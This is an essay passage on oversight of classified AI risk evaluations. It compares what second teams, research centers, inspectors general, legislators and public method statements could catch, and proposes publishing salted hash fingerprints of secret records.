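With tiered disclosure, reviewers could examine the secret part of a model while the public saw only its method and results. The two groups would catch different mistakes.

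| Check | Could find | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second cleared team | Calculation errors, eccentric judgments | False evidence given to both teams |
| Federally funded research center | Faulty tests, weak methods | Assumptions it shares with its sponsor |
| Inspector general | Broken rules, conflicts of interest, suppressed dissent | A wrong estimate that followed the rules |
| Cleared legislators | Public claims that contradict secret findings | Technical errors |
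| Public statement of method | Ambiguous questions, missing expertise, bad formulas | False evidence |

A second cleared team should make its own estimate before it sees the first team's. Suppose one team gives a node a probability of 0.02 and the other gives it 0.2. One of them must be wrong by a factor of at least √10, or about 3.2. The organiser would know that there was a serious error without knowing the true value. Agreement is less informative, because both teams may have trusted the same bad source, as several US agencies did over Iraq.

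The second team should therefore be able to question the agency about its sources and should write its own software. In the example of the faulty scoring program, a team that only reran the program would get the same 64 per cent. The committee that reviewed the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment found a wrong formula because it worked through the mathematics itself.

When two groups find a problem separately, the evidence is stronger than when one group reads and approves the other's work. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic recently said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

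The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers to assess the classified evaluations. Its candidates are centers at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on AI developers for funding. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, so that companies could at least tell whether they qualify.

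These centers are well placed to find a broken test or a badly chosen threshold. The Federation sees their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, but a center may hesitate to tell an important customer that its test is poor. It would help if a different agency paid for the review, and if the center's dissenting findings automatically went to Congress. A review that took three weeks would use up most of the 30-day window, though a report finished after that could still improve the test for the next model.

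Inspectors general investigate waste, misconduct and rule-breaking inside their own agencies, and can read classified records and interview staff in confidence. An inspector general could establish whether the NSA applied the same threshold to every company, whether an expert had a financial interest in the result, or whether a manager removed a dissenting estimate from the file. Inspectors general are much less able to judge whether a probability should have been 0.05 or 0.2. The secretaries of defence, the Treasury and homeland security, whose departments run the AI tests, can also block an inspector general's inquiry on national security grounds, although they must then tell Congress.

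Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, without a background investigation. Those on the intelligence committees also have cleared staff and can demand briefings. They are in the best position to notice when an agency sounds more confident in public than in its secret assessment, as happened with Iraq in 2002. But they have to read the assessment to notice, and the Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary of the classified Iraq estimate. Legislators who do find a problem often can't describe it in public, so they have to rely on private pressure or control of the agency's budget.

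Hickok criticises the order for not requiring an unclassified summary for Congress and for giving no role to GAO, Congress's audit agency. GAO could do much of the technical reading for busy legislators. Requiring annual reports would also save Congress from having to learn about changes from a newspaper, as Budd apparently did.

The easiest check is a public statement of how the panel worked. It could give the members' fields and types of employer, how many had direct experience of the problem, and any financial interests. It could also explain how the organiser combined the members' answers and how much they disagreed. An outsider could then notice that a panel on biological attacks had no one with laboratory experience, or that eight of its ten members worked for one contractor. The descriptions need to be broad enough to protect the members, since a panel's only "former missile engineer"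 may be easy to identify.

People without clearances can also point out weaknesses in a method before anyone uses it on secrets. For example, NIST is inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring the uplift from AI, though it isn't clear whether the NSA will follow the guide in classified work.

Readers of a public statement have to trust the agency that it is accurate. The agency can make later checks easier by publishing a digital fingerprint of the full secret record on the day the panel finishes. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. If the agency declassifies the record in 20 years, historians can confirm that nobody has rewritten the estimate. The agency must add a long random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, someone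 who guessed the wording of a short record could try every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.
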